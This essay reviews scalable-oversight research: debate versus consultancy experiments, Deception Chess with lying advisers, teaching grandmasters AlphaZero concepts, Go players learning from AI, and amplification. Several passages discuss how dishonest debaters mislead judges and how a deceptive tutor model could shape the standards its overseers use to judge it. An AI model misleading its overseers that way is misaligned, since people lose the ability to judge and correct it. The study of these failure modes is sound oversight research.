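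Michael and colleagues compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single person who argues for an assigned answer that has a 50% chance of being wrong. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). They estimate that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer marked as correct.

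Judges did better in debates than in consultancies, even though debaters revealed less of the story on average (3.5%, compared with 5.8% for consultants). Consultancy was so slow and unreliable that, after the penalties, the average judge scored −1.24, worse than they would have scored by flipping a coin at the start.

Judges often went wrong because they never saw a crucial passage. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and in 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater hadn't made good use of the evidence in the story. Judges also missed a clear argument from the honest side in 38% of the failed debates.

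Michael and colleagues also replaced the human debaters and consultants with GPT-4, and debate's advantage disappeared. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 quoted fewer than half as many characters per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates had already been quoted.

The positive result comes from a small and unusual group of 19 participants, who took turns debating and judging. Twelve belonged to New York University's debate team and six to the research team. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues recount in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) that in two earlier studies on QuALITY, human debates of one and two turns had not significantly improved judges' accuracy.

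In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debate between models improved judges' accuracy on the same kind of question. For each turn, the debating model wrote 16 drafts and a second model chose the most persuasive one. The researchers recruited 30 people as judges and kept 21, selecting them on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions, without using the correct answers. These judges scored 60% with no help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. In earlier work, people who could read the story scored 89% on a slightly less selective set of questions. Letting judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy.

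Khan and colleagues then tested how much of this was due to the arguing by giving model judges debates that contained only quotations, only arguments, or both. Judges did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone, because free text made it easier for the debater with the wrong answer to lie persuasively. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find that format more natural to read. They ran this comparison only with model judges, so human judges may get more from the arguments. Still, the result suggests that debate helps on this task mainly by getting two opponents to find the relevant passages.

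That limits what we can infer from the 88% about other gaps. Khan and colleagues say that their strong and weak sides differ only in access to information, and that without verified quotations a liar could invent a different story. They expect debates in other fields to need other kinds of evidence, such as simulators in mathematics or experimental data in physics. They also note that a model may have learned things in training that it can't easily cite and that no particular tool can easily verify. A system that discovered something new might have data to support it, but it couldn't quote the answer from any existing text.

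More encouragingly for the supervision of stronger systems, model judges became more accurate as Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive, though more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares consultancy to the ordinary case of one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. If that comparison holds, people who rely on a single assistant could become easier to mislead as it becomes more persuasive, although ordinary assistants, unlike the consultants, aren't assigned the wrong answer half the time.

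### The same method with nothing hidden

Kenton and colleagues used nine sets of questions to test how much debate depends on a hidden text. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, one of which included images, the judge had the same material as the debaters, so any difference between them was in ability. All the judges were language models, and the debaters were Gemini Pro 1.5. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answered alone, leaving out the questions with images.

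| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | Debate no better | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Debate better | Debate worse |

GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 are the most informative judges here because they were weaker than the debaters but able enough to use a debate. Debate helped both of them when an article was hidden from them. Kenton and colleagues describe the benefit as small or absent when nothing was hidden. So most of the clear benefit of debate over the judge answering alone came from tasks where the debaters could pass on text the judge couldn't see.

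GPQA appears in both forms. In one version, the debaters could quote from an expert's written explanation of the correct answer, while in the other, both sides had only the question. The explanation turns a gap in ability into a gap in access to a text, and Kenton and colleagues note that it makes GPQA much simpler.

Even on the hidden-article tasks, all judges, including the weakest, did better when they could read the article than under any form of oversight. Giving the judge the missing text is therefore a better choice than debate whenever the text can be shared.

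Kenton and colleagues also read 12 debates about logic puzzles that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own. Often the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the dishonest argument, but the judge failed to use the correction. In those cases the judge had the relevant information but couldn't follow the argument, even though it was the same model as the debaters. A weaker judge would presumably have at least as much trouble.

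The weak results may not be final. Kenton and colleagues suspect that standard training prepares models to answer questions directly rather than to judge debates, so practice at judging might help. They also only prompted the debaters, whereas the original proposal was to train them through debate. The models they used date from 2024 or earlier.

Debate did beat consultancy on every type of task. When the stronger model, Gemini Pro 1.5, could choose which answer to defend, it picked the right one on 88% of the hidden-article questions, 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden and 71% of the questions with images. Judges who talked to it alone tended to accept its choice whether it was right or wrong. When a second model argued the other side, judges caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones. That could be a worthwhile tradeoff for an overseer whose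 main job is to notice when a strong system is mistaken.

In the more recent *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges correctly judged 70.1% of controversial factual claims after a debate, and debate beat consultancy for every type of judge. Michael and colleagues had not tested cases like this, since their judges began with no strong opinion. Comparing the 70.1% with the 88% that Khan and colleagues reported means little, because the questions are so different. Language models imitating particular human judges reached 78.5%, so people may not be the best weak judges available.

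Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) that existing experiments on debate do not generalise to other oversight methods. They propose scoring any method by how much better an agent does by telling the truth than by deceiving. Results from Kenton and colleagues suggest that even the same method may not generalise from one kind of gap to another.

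### Users who cannot write a specification

Zhou and colleagues built a system for users who can't specify a website as a professional would. It breaks the specification into a tree of small decisions and asks about one at a time. Users mostly choose or rank options, but they can also say they don't care or don't know. The system carries each preference forward and revises the remaining questions accordingly.

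Zhou and colleagues ran 37 test cases with simulated users and measured what fraction of the intended requirements ended up in the document. With GPT-5, ordinary conversation scored 0.503 and the tree of questions scored 0.670. The largest improvement was with Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 0.359 to 0.554, a relative gain of 54%. But a Gemini coding tool that asked the user nothing scored 0.464, which was better than ordinary conversation, and the tree's relative gain over that tool was only 19%.

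The only evidence from real users comes from one non-expert who worked through ten cases. The scores rose as this person answered more questions, which is encouraging but is almost no evidence of how people in general would do.

Knowledge also moves in the opposite direction here from the other experiments. Only the user knows what the website is for, and the user never acquires the model's professional skill. Offering options lets the user contribute preferences without that skill, but the user depends on the model to offer the right options. Zhou and colleagues warn that the accumulated preferences may amplify an early misunderstanding.

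They also left the hardest part of overseeing a coding model, supervising the code itself, to future work. They scored the specification instead because reviewing a large codebase takes substantial expertise. When they had websites built from the specifications, a language model scored the results, and the fraction of requirements met rose from 0.338 without interaction to 0.656 with it. The user could have approved an excellent specification and still had no way to tell whether the code was safe to run.

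### Chess players with lying advisers

Chess ratings make gaps in skill easy to measure. In Deception Chess, a weak player faces an opponent who should beat them and gets advice from three stronger players, two of whom secretly want the player to lose. Volunteers played two informal games online, each against a computer program and with three hours on the clock.

In the first game the player had a rating of very roughly 800 to 900, the advisers 1500 to 1600 and the program perhaps 1200 to 1300. The player won, but afterwards thought it 70% likely that one of the liars was the honest adviser. The liars had given good advice early on to earn trust. At one point the honest adviser recommended a bad queen move, and a liar talked the player out of it. Later the honest adviser suggested giving up a pawn to reach a simpler, winning position, but the player found the idea too suspicious and refused.

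The gap was wider in the second game. The player was new to chess, the advisers were rated about 1900, and the program had an official rating of 1400. The player lost. The decisive mistake was capturing a rook, which let White take Black's queen. One of the liars had suggested the capture. The honest adviser insisted it was a horrible blunder, but the player was short of time and took the rook anyway. The advisers found it hard to discuss more than a move or two ahead with a beginner, so they fell back on general strategy, where the honest adviser had more trouble showing why his suggestions were better.

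The player in the second game also struggled with chess notation and believed there was only one liar. These problems make the two games hard to compare, but they may also be realistic, since people overseeing a superhuman system could be confused and short of time too. Two games can't establish that honest advice becomes less useful as the gap widens. They do suggest that this might happen because the overseer can no longer follow the detailed reasons needed to tell good advice from bad.

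The first game also shows why it's risky to judge oversight by its outcome, since the player won while trusting the wrong person. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar concern about research in this area. Most studies have checked whether judges reach the correct verdict on a solution, but few have checked whether judges who reject a flawed solution have found the flaw. A judge who relies on superficial cues might do well on easy problems but fail on harder ones.

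To measure this, Recchia and colleagues assembled solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding, law and the invented language Lojban, with errors marked by experts. Some of the coding examples include a correct verdict that the program is wrong, supported by an argument that misidentifies the error. A score based only on verdicts would count that as a success. Catching the mistake requires experts who can find the real error, so researchers can't use this method on work that no human understands.

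### Which gaps remain untested

| What the overseer lacked | Experiment | What helped | Who already had what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A text | Michael and colleagues, Khan and colleagues | Verified quotations | Anyone who had read the story |
| Time to read | Bowman and colleagues, QuALITY | Pointers to passages the person could look up | Anyone with half an hour |
| Facts | Bowman and colleagues, MMLU | Answers to small factual questions | People who had studied the subject |
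| Reasoning ability | Kenton and colleagues, nothing hidden | Debate, slightly or not at all | Stronger models and the people who set the questions |
| Skill at writing specifications | Zhou and colleagues | A choice among options | Professional developers |
| Skill at chess | Deception Chess | Advice, in one game of two | Stronger players |

The best evidence with human judges comes from experiments where the judges lack a text, which is the easiest thing to supply. The evidence on missing facts comes from four people and a model from 2022. Experiments on gaps in reasoning, which are the most relevant to superhuman systems, have mostly used models as overseers and have produced the weakest results.

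No experiment in the table gave the overseer a problem that required knowledge no human has, such as a concept nobody had yet formed. This is partly because of how researchers choose their questions. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues took only questions that every earlier reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. GPQA Diamond keeps a question only if both expert checkers got it right. These filters are sensible, because a disputed answer key would make the scores meaningless. But they remove the questions that experts get wrong, which most resemble the questions people would want a superhuman system to answer.

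The experiments also measured whether the overseer chose the right answer, not whether they could manage without help the next time. A judge who has seen 3.5% of a story can answer one question about it without knowing the story. That may be good enough for oversight, but it leaves open whether a system could pass on its knowledge.

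## Teaching people what only a machine knows

If a system could teach its overseers what it knows, they could judge its work for themselves. Ordinary teaching needs someone who already has the skill, like the professionals who checked trainee chick sexers' birds. When no human has the skill, the machine has to do the teaching, and usually the grading as well. Mathematicians who study an AI's proof also learn from a machine, but they can check each step themselves. The best tests of whether people can learn what only a machine knows come from chess and Go, where programs are far stronger than any person and can score every move.

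*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) is the final version of a study that Schut and colleagues released as a preprint in 2023. They wanted to teach grandmasters something that AlphaZero had learned and people had not, so they first had to find it without knowing what it would look like.

### Finding an idea inside AlphaZero

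AlphaZero cannot explain in words why it chooses one plan over another. Schut and colleagues instead studied its *activations*, the numbers that each layer of its neural network computes for a position. In the layers they chose, every position becomes a list of 16,384 numbers.

They took the line of play that AlphaZero's search had chosen from some starting position and compared it with a line that the search had considered and rated worse. They then looked for a list of weights *v* such that, at every step *t*,

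*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻

Here *z*ₜ⁺ is the list of activations along the chosen line, *z*ₜ⁻ is the list along the rejected line, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. If *v* measured something like the activity of White's pieces, the inequality would mean that the chosen line always has at least as much of it as the rejected one. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality. (A list of zeros satisfies the condition as written, so the procedure needs some further requirement, such as a minimum margin.)

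Many lists of weights can pass this test. Suppose a layer had only three numbers, and the chosen line gave (2, 7, 1) while the rejected line gave (1, 7, 3). A positive weight on the first number separates the two lines, but so does a negative weight on the third. Schut and colleagues narrowed the choice by adding more rejected lines, which branched off from the chosen line at later moves. From the lists that passed every comparison, they took the one whose entries had the smallest sum, ignoring signs. This tends to set most entries to zero, which leaves out irrelevant information.

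They call the result a *concept*, which they define as a unit of knowledge. If the same weights separate AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one in another position, that position is an example of the concept and can serve as a puzzle.

To find advanced ideas, the researchers concentrated on positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61% against the weaker. An idea that explains such a disagreement is probably one AlphaZero learned late in training.

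### Filtering for teachable and new ideas

This procedure produces many candidate concepts, some of which apply to only one position or repeat what strong players already know. Schut and colleagues therefore kept only concepts they could teach to another network. The pupil was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved partway through training, that could play chess but did not seem to have learned the concept. To choose the pupil, they measured how often each saved version picked the same move as the finished AlphaZero on examples of the concept, and used the latest version that agreed less than 20% of the time. They trained this pupil to imitate AlphaZero on some of the examples and tested it on others.

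After fifty passes through a small set of examples, the pupils reached a level that would otherwise have taken 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of self-play training. Pupils that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, again with AlphaZero's moves as the answers, improved much less.

Schut and colleagues report that 97.6% of the concepts dropped out at this stage. They attribute the loss to how they chose the pupil, which had to agree with AlphaZero on fewer than 20% of the examples. That rule concerns what a pupil knows before the lesson, not how well it learns. No grandmaster saw any of the rejected concepts, so the figure doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

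The remaining concepts also had to be new to humans. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted how many independent directions each set of activations spanned. The activations from AlphaZero's games spanned more directions in both of the layers they later searched for concepts (8,269 to 7,857 and 6,771 to 6,544). The positions themselves were no more varied, spanning 728 directions for AlphaZero's games and 730 for the grandmasters', so the difference arose inside the network.

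They then scored each concept by how much harder it was to rebuild from the human directions than from AlphaZero's:

novelty(*v*) = min ‖*v* − Σ *βᵢhᵢ*‖² − min ‖*v* − Σ *γᵢaᵢ*‖²

The *hᵢ* are directions from the human games and the *aᵢ* are directions from AlphaZero's, with the same number of each. The coefficients *βᵢ* and *γᵢ* are chosen to make each reconstruction as close as possible. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of directions they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 original candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

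A concept could pass the novelty filter and still be familiar to people. The filter compares games, and a grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely play it, perhaps because it is too risky under time pressure. The filter also relies on how AlphaZero's network represents human games, which may leave out much of what the players were thinking.

### Lessons for four world champions

The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each studied a different set of three or four concepts, 13 in all. The grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nearly every concept had four puzzles at each stage. Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles between the first and last stages at random and never told the grandmasters which puzzles shared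 a concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

(The published table gives the fourth grandmaster's gain as six points, which would be right for 7 of 16.)

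One grandmaster went from solving none of the first four puzzles for a concept to solving two of a later four. In one of the first puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero puts the bishop on g5 first, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, then retreats it to e3. The pawn move weakens the position of Black's king, though the bishop's detour looks like a waste of time. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points of material for six by the usual count. This sacrifice leaves White better if Black's pawn is on h6 but lost if it isn't.

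Another puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move. In one continuation, White then sacrifices a pawn in front of its own king, an idea the grandmaster called "not natural".

It is hard to say what these two positions have in common. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept uses tactical threats to achieve long-term aims, often by improving where White's pieces stand, but they warn that this description may not fully capture it. They also found links to concepts that already have names, including gaining space and recapturing pieces. So the grandmaster may have learned something that nobody, including the researchers, can yet put into words. Professional chick sexers were in roughly the same situation before anyone wrote down a rule, except that in this case the first expert was a program.

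Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. But each stage had only four puzzles, so one lucky or unlucky answer changes a score by 25 percentage points. Where a score didn't rise, the concept may have been beyond the grandmaster, or the grandmaster may have needed more examples or more time. Schut and colleagues gave the grandmasters a fixed amount of time and think that more might have led to deeper insights.

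### How much the grandmasters' scores establish

All four grandmasters improved, but the fourth improved by only one puzzle. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. That standard error seems too small given their own counts. If scores rose on eight concepts and fell on two, for a total gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least about 0.3, and the gain would be less than three standard errors above zero. The result is still positive but much less certain, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

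The study also had no control group. By the last stage, the grandmasters had seen AlphaZero's answers to a dozen or more puzzles and knew that the natural move was often wrong. This could have helped them with the new puzzles even if they had learned nothing about any particular concept. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely with players at this level, who routinely look for moves that aren't obvious. They could have tested it by having a second group of grandmasters study random positions from AlphaZero's games. They did make this comparison with the networks, and found that networks that studied examples of one concept also got better at random positions, so some of what the networks learned was more general than the concept.

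In 1988 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine learning, proposed calling a learning program "ultra-strong" if it could teach what it had learned to a person, who then performed better than they would have by studying the same data alone. The AlphaZero study instead measured improvement over no teaching at all. To meet Michie's standard, AlphaZero's lessons would have to help a grandmaster more than reading through its games would. That would not be easy, because chess players had already extracted ideas from those games by hand.

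"Solved" here means matching AlphaZero's own move, which Schut and colleagues took as the right answer. This is reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero has shown its strength by winning games. But learning to find a system's preferred answer is different from learning to judge whether that answer is good. If the system had a subtle flaw, a successful lesson could pass the flaw on to the overseer, who would then be less likely to notice it.

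It is also unclear how much of the knowledge was new to the grandmasters. They solved a quarter of the puzzles before any teaching. They may have found some of those moves for reasons unrelated to the concept, but in some cases they may already have known the idea.

Finally, Schut and colleagues chose concepts and pupils that gave teaching a good chance of working. They kept only concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn, and looked only for ideas that a simple list of weights can represent. They recruited world champions because they suspected that only experts at the frontier of human knowledge could learn what lies just beyond it. These choices are sensible for testing whether such teaching is ever possible, but they leave open how much of a machine's knowledge people could learn and whether an ordinary expert could learn any of it.

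### Go professionals after AlphaGo

Go offers evidence from hundreds of players, although nobody designed it as an experiment. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol using tactics that professionals found very strange. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, looked at whether human professionals then got better. They collected 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals had made between January 2014 and March 2020, and used another strong program, Leela Zero, to evaluate them. Their measure for the *k*th move of a game is

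Δₖ = *V*(position after the AI's move) − *V*(position after the human's move)

where *V* is the program's estimate of the player's chance of winning. A player who makes the program's own choice scores zero, and a larger gap means a worse move. On average, a professional's move reduced their estimated chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points compared with the program's choice.

Seeing AlphaGo's moves helped players very little on its own. DeepMind published the moves, including those from 50 games AlphaGo had played against itself, but not the calculations behind them, and players argued about what the moves were for. The gap narrowed noticeably only after October 2017, when Leela Zero was released as open-source software. Developers then built tools that let players review their own games and see several promising moves for each position, each with an estimated chance of winning. A player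 who disagreed with the program could try a different move and see how it would respond.

South Korea's compulsory military service provided a comparison group. Men have to serve for 18 to 24 months, and players confined to a base had little chance to study with the new programs. These players showed no significant improvement. After the open-source release, the average gap over the first 50 moves fell by 0.28 percentage points more for players with access than for those without (standard error 0.09). Between AlphaGo's match and the release, the difference was only 0.08 (standard error 0.13), so there may have been no effect. The researchers also found no significant difference between players who were in the army before AlphaGo and those who weren't, so military life alone doesn't seem to explain the result. But players in the army also missed conversations with colleagues who were learning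 from the programs, so some of the benefit may have come from other people.

Shin and colleagues conclude that professionals learned from seeing the AI's reasoning, not from seeing its actions alone. That may be right, but other things changed at the same time. The tools let players get as many examples as they wanted from positions they cared about, with immediate feedback on their own ideas. Players also had another year and a half to think about AlphaGo's games. And the tools showed their "reasoning" only as lines of play and chances of winning, with no explanation in words, so players still had to work out the principles for themselves.

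The improvement was concentrated in the first 50 moves of the game. Shin and colleagues found no improvement between moves 51 and 140, even though the gap between humans and the AI is largest in the middle of the game. They suggest that these positions may be too complex, and vary too much between games, for players to learn new principles from them. If so, players learned reusable ideas from the tools but not how to calculate an unfamiliar position as well as a machine. Alternatively, the middle of the game may have the most room for improvement, and players may not have studied it enough yet.

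### Learning or copying?

The opening is also the easiest part of a game to memorise, so the professionals might have been repeating the programs' moves. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, tested this with 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They used the program KataGo to find the best move in each position and estimate how much worse the human's choice was. The quality of play changed comparatively little over the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, then rose sharply.

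About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's first choice. When the researchers excluded these, the quality of the remaining moves still rose after 2016. It also rose for moves immediately after an opponent had departed from KataGo's choices, when a player could no longer follow a memorised sequence. Quality rose for moves 21 to 50 as well, even though by move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence of moves found in no earlier recorded game.

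These tests make pure memorisation unlikely, but they don't rule out every kind of copying. The study tools display several good moves, so a player who remembered a program's second choice would count as having disagreed with it. A new game can also contain a familiar corner pattern, and the player may have memorised a good reply to it. Even then, the player has to recognise when the reply fits the rest of the board, which is a large part of the skill.

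Players also started to leave familiar sequences earlier. Before the new programs, the first move that took a game out of the historical records was on average 0.61 points worse, on the researchers' index of quality, than other moves by the same player at the same stage. Afterwards it was about 0.09 points worse. Some of these new moves presumably came straight from a program, but players also made new moves earlier when those moves differed from KataGo's first choice. It looks as if players had gained knowledge they could use to come up with ideas of their own.

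As in the chess study, a program graded the answers, but Go provides a separate check in the results of games between people. In the 2020 study, Shin and colleagues found that the average gap was 3.43 percentage points for winners' moves and 3.88 for losers' moves. The program's evaluations therefore track success against human opponents as well as agreement with the program.

The Go studies are stronger evidence than the chess experiment that people can be taught things no human knew. They cover far more players, and the players improved in real matches. But they don't identify particular ideas that players learned, as the chess experiment does, though it used only a handful of puzzles for each idea.

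### Where human concepts fade inside a network

Teaching is easier when the teacher and the pupil already share some concepts, and people share many with AlphaZero. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its network, even though it was trained without any human games.

This overlap may not extend all the way through a network. In a 2025 paper, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues examined a different chess program, which plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They took positions that experts had labelled with six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight), and tried several methods of detecting each concept from the activations at different layers. In the early layers, their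 best method was right about 80 to 85% of the time for well-defined concepts. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65%. Guessing on a yes-or-no question would give about 50%.

Lomasov and colleagues describe the deeper layers as increasingly "alien" and see a conflict between playing well and thinking in human concepts. Their measurements support only a weaker claim, because the last layers of a network have to produce a move, and information about the centre may disappear once the network has used it. The information may also remain in a form these methods can't detect. Since the program plays at the level of human grandmasters, its deeper layers need not contain any knowledge that people lack.

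People can also learn concepts that are very unlike existing human ones. Schut and colleagues looked for new ideas in the late layers of AlphaZero, and the grandmasters apparently learned some of them. The programs are too different to compare directly, but the chess lessons are a reason not to treat unfamiliar representations as proof that a gap can't be closed.

A more practical problem for teaching is that a person and a machine may seem to share a concept when they only partly do. Lomasov and colleagues also tested their methods on Chess960, a version of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting positions but keeps the same strategic principles. After training on ordinary chess, their best method detected knight outposts correctly 84% of the time in ordinary positions but only 72% of the time in Chess960. They take this as a sign that the program relies on memorised patterns, though the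 detector might also have failed to transfer. Either way, an overseer who has checked that a system uses a concept as people do in familiar cases can't assume it will in new ones.

### Models that tutor their overseers

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model can try to explain itself. Been Kim, one of the researchers on the AlphaZero study, and colleagues at Google DeepMind have proposed using models as tutors. Their paper, *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025), describes a conversation in which the model tracks what a user knows and where they are confused, then uses this to decide what to explain next. The aim is for the user to understand the model better, including any superhuman knowledge it has.

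The researchers draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn best from tasks slightly too hard to do alone but possible with guidance. In a hypothetical example, a version of AlphaZero built on a language model tutors a player who understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It designs puzzles for that weakness, introduces a superhuman concept in small steps and answers the player's questions. When no human word fits a concept, the researchers suggest giving the model a new word. In related work, they had already added words to a model's vocabulary for concepts such as the model's own notion of a "good" answer.

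The Go results give some support to interactive teaching. The four chess grandmasters could look at AlphaZero's continuations but couldn't see how it would respond to a move of their own, and Schut and colleagues suggest adding this. Go players could do this once they had the open-source tools, and that was when they improved. But those tools did not adapt to what each player already knew, so that part of the proposal, its most distinctive, is still untested.

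To test whether a lesson has worked, Kim and colleagues propose asking the person to predict how the machine would classify a new example. The person might judge whether a chess position involves a particular superhuman concept, and researchers would compare that answer with the machine's. If they can't obtain the machine's classification, they can measure whether the person gets better at the task itself, for instance by checking whether a chess player's rating rises.

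Someone could pass the first test and fail the second, for example by learning to predict exactly which answers a biased model will rate as good when those answers are no better than others. Prediction is still useful to an overseer, who could notice when a system did something unexpected. But only the second test gives evidence that the machine's concept is worth having, and it requires a measure of performance that doesn't depend on the machine. Chess ratings provide such a measure, but nobody has an equivalent for much of the work that people might want from a superhuman system.

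Tutoring also depends on the model being willing to teach honestly. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach may be the wrong tool for a deceptive model, and they think methods for inspecting a model's internals may be better suited to high-stakes safety work. A deceptive tutor could shape the standards by which its pupil later judged it. Kim and colleagues also point out that models often don't know why they behave as they do, so even a sincere explanation can be wrong.

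One proposed partial safeguard is for researchers to question a model while altering parts of its network, then check whether its explanations match the effects of the alterations. A lying model would have to keep its explanations consistent with evidence the researchers could produce at any moment. This might expose some false explanations, but only if researchers understand the model's internals well enough to recognise a mismatch.

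Even good teaching may be too slow for overseers who have to make decisions now. Go professionals had tools that could answer any question about a position, yet their middle-game play showed no visible improvement two years after those tools appeared. An overseer who must approve a system's work this week needs a way to judge it without first acquiring the system's skill.

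## Breaking a judgment into steps a person can check

An overseer who has no time to learn a system's skill may still be able to judge its work one piece at a time. For example, someone who could never run an airline can check whether one of its invoices adds up. If every piece of a judgment were that small, many people or copies of an AI model could each take one, and somebody could combine their answers. Researchers call this *factored cognition*. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes a version in which one person breaks up a hard task so that no single piece takes them too long.

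Amplification and debate both rely on breaking a question into subquestions. In amplification, copies of a model answer every subquestion, while in debate the judge has to answer only the one on which the two sides still disagree.

### Amplification and HCH

Christiano and colleagues describe amplification as a training loop with a person *H* and an agent *X*. To answer a question, *H* thinks of useful subquestions, copies of *X* answer them, and *H* combines the results. *X* then trains on these joint answers, which should be better than anything it could produce alone. That makes *X* a better helper for the next round.

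At first *X* answers at random, so *H* can correctly answer only questions that need no help. *X* learns to imitate those answers, and *H* can then use *X*'s help to answer slightly harder questions, which *X* learns to answer in turn. If *H* asks five subquestions each time, ten levels of questions correspond to a team with 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, members at the bottom level. Nobody has to assemble this team, because *X* learns to give its answers directly.

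Paul Christiano has also described an idealised version called *HCH*, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In it, a person named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can then consult copies of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. Each person in HCH thinks only briefly, but together they can do an enormous amount of thinking.

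HCH can oversee a system that knows more than Hugh only if a large team of non-experts who each think briefly can match an expert. Comparing HCH to a single person thinking for a very long time only partly supports this, because that person also learns along the way. Someone who studies contract law for a year acquires new concepts and practices using them, while every copy of Hugh starts with what Hugh knows today and can learn only what fits into a short exchange. HCH might match the year of study if its results can be passed on as short statements, but there is much less reason to expect this if the result is a skill.

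For each round of training, Christiano and colleagues need only the weaker assumption that a person coordinating several copies of *X* does somewhat better than one copy. Even a 10% improvement would give *X* something to learn from. Human organisations do often outperform individuals, as they point out, but a hospital does well partly because it employs surgeons, and no organisation consists of copies of one layperson. The improvements would also have to continue until *X* was good enough to be useful.

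Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five small algorithmic tasks. In one, the model had to work out where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same shuffle. The question of where an item is after 40 shuffles can be split into where it is after 20 and where an item starting from there would be after 20 more. With amplification, the model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as with ordinary training on correct answers. Amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

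These results show that the training loop can work when a good way of splitting the task already exists. The researchers had written the splitting rules as code, and no person took part. They say the experiments provide no evidence about whether humans can split interesting real-world tasks.

### A house, a face and a Go position

Choosing where to buy a house can be split into many small questions. Suppose a buyer compares 100 cities, each with 25 neighbourhoods, on 20 features such as safety, price and distance to a station. Answering the resulting 50,000 questions at ten minutes each would take one person over four years of full-time work, but 50,000 helpers working at once could finish in ten minutes. Other helpers could then summarise each neighbourhood and compare the summaries in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. With 2,500 neighbourhoods, this takes 12 rounds. If the best neighbourhood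 has a 1% chance of wrongly losing each comparison, it wins the tournament about 89% of the time (0.99¹² ≈ 0.89).

This works because the buyer already knows which features matter and a helper can report each one in a few words without losing much. Christiano and colleagues sketch a similar breakdown for comparing two designs for a public transport system, with separate branches for considerations such as construction costs, reliability and effects on the landscape. Somebody still has to decide how much each of these matters, and the researchers hope the model would learn those value judgments too.

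Suppose the buyer wants helpers to find an old friend in photographs of a crowd. The helpers have never met her. Each could describe a small part of a face, but the buyer can't say which descriptions would identify the friend. A neural network could do the job with billions of multiplications, and the helpers could carry out each one by hand. But the numbers in the network come from training on photographs, so checking every multiplication would confirm that the helpers had run the program correctly without giving them any reason to believe that it recognises faces.

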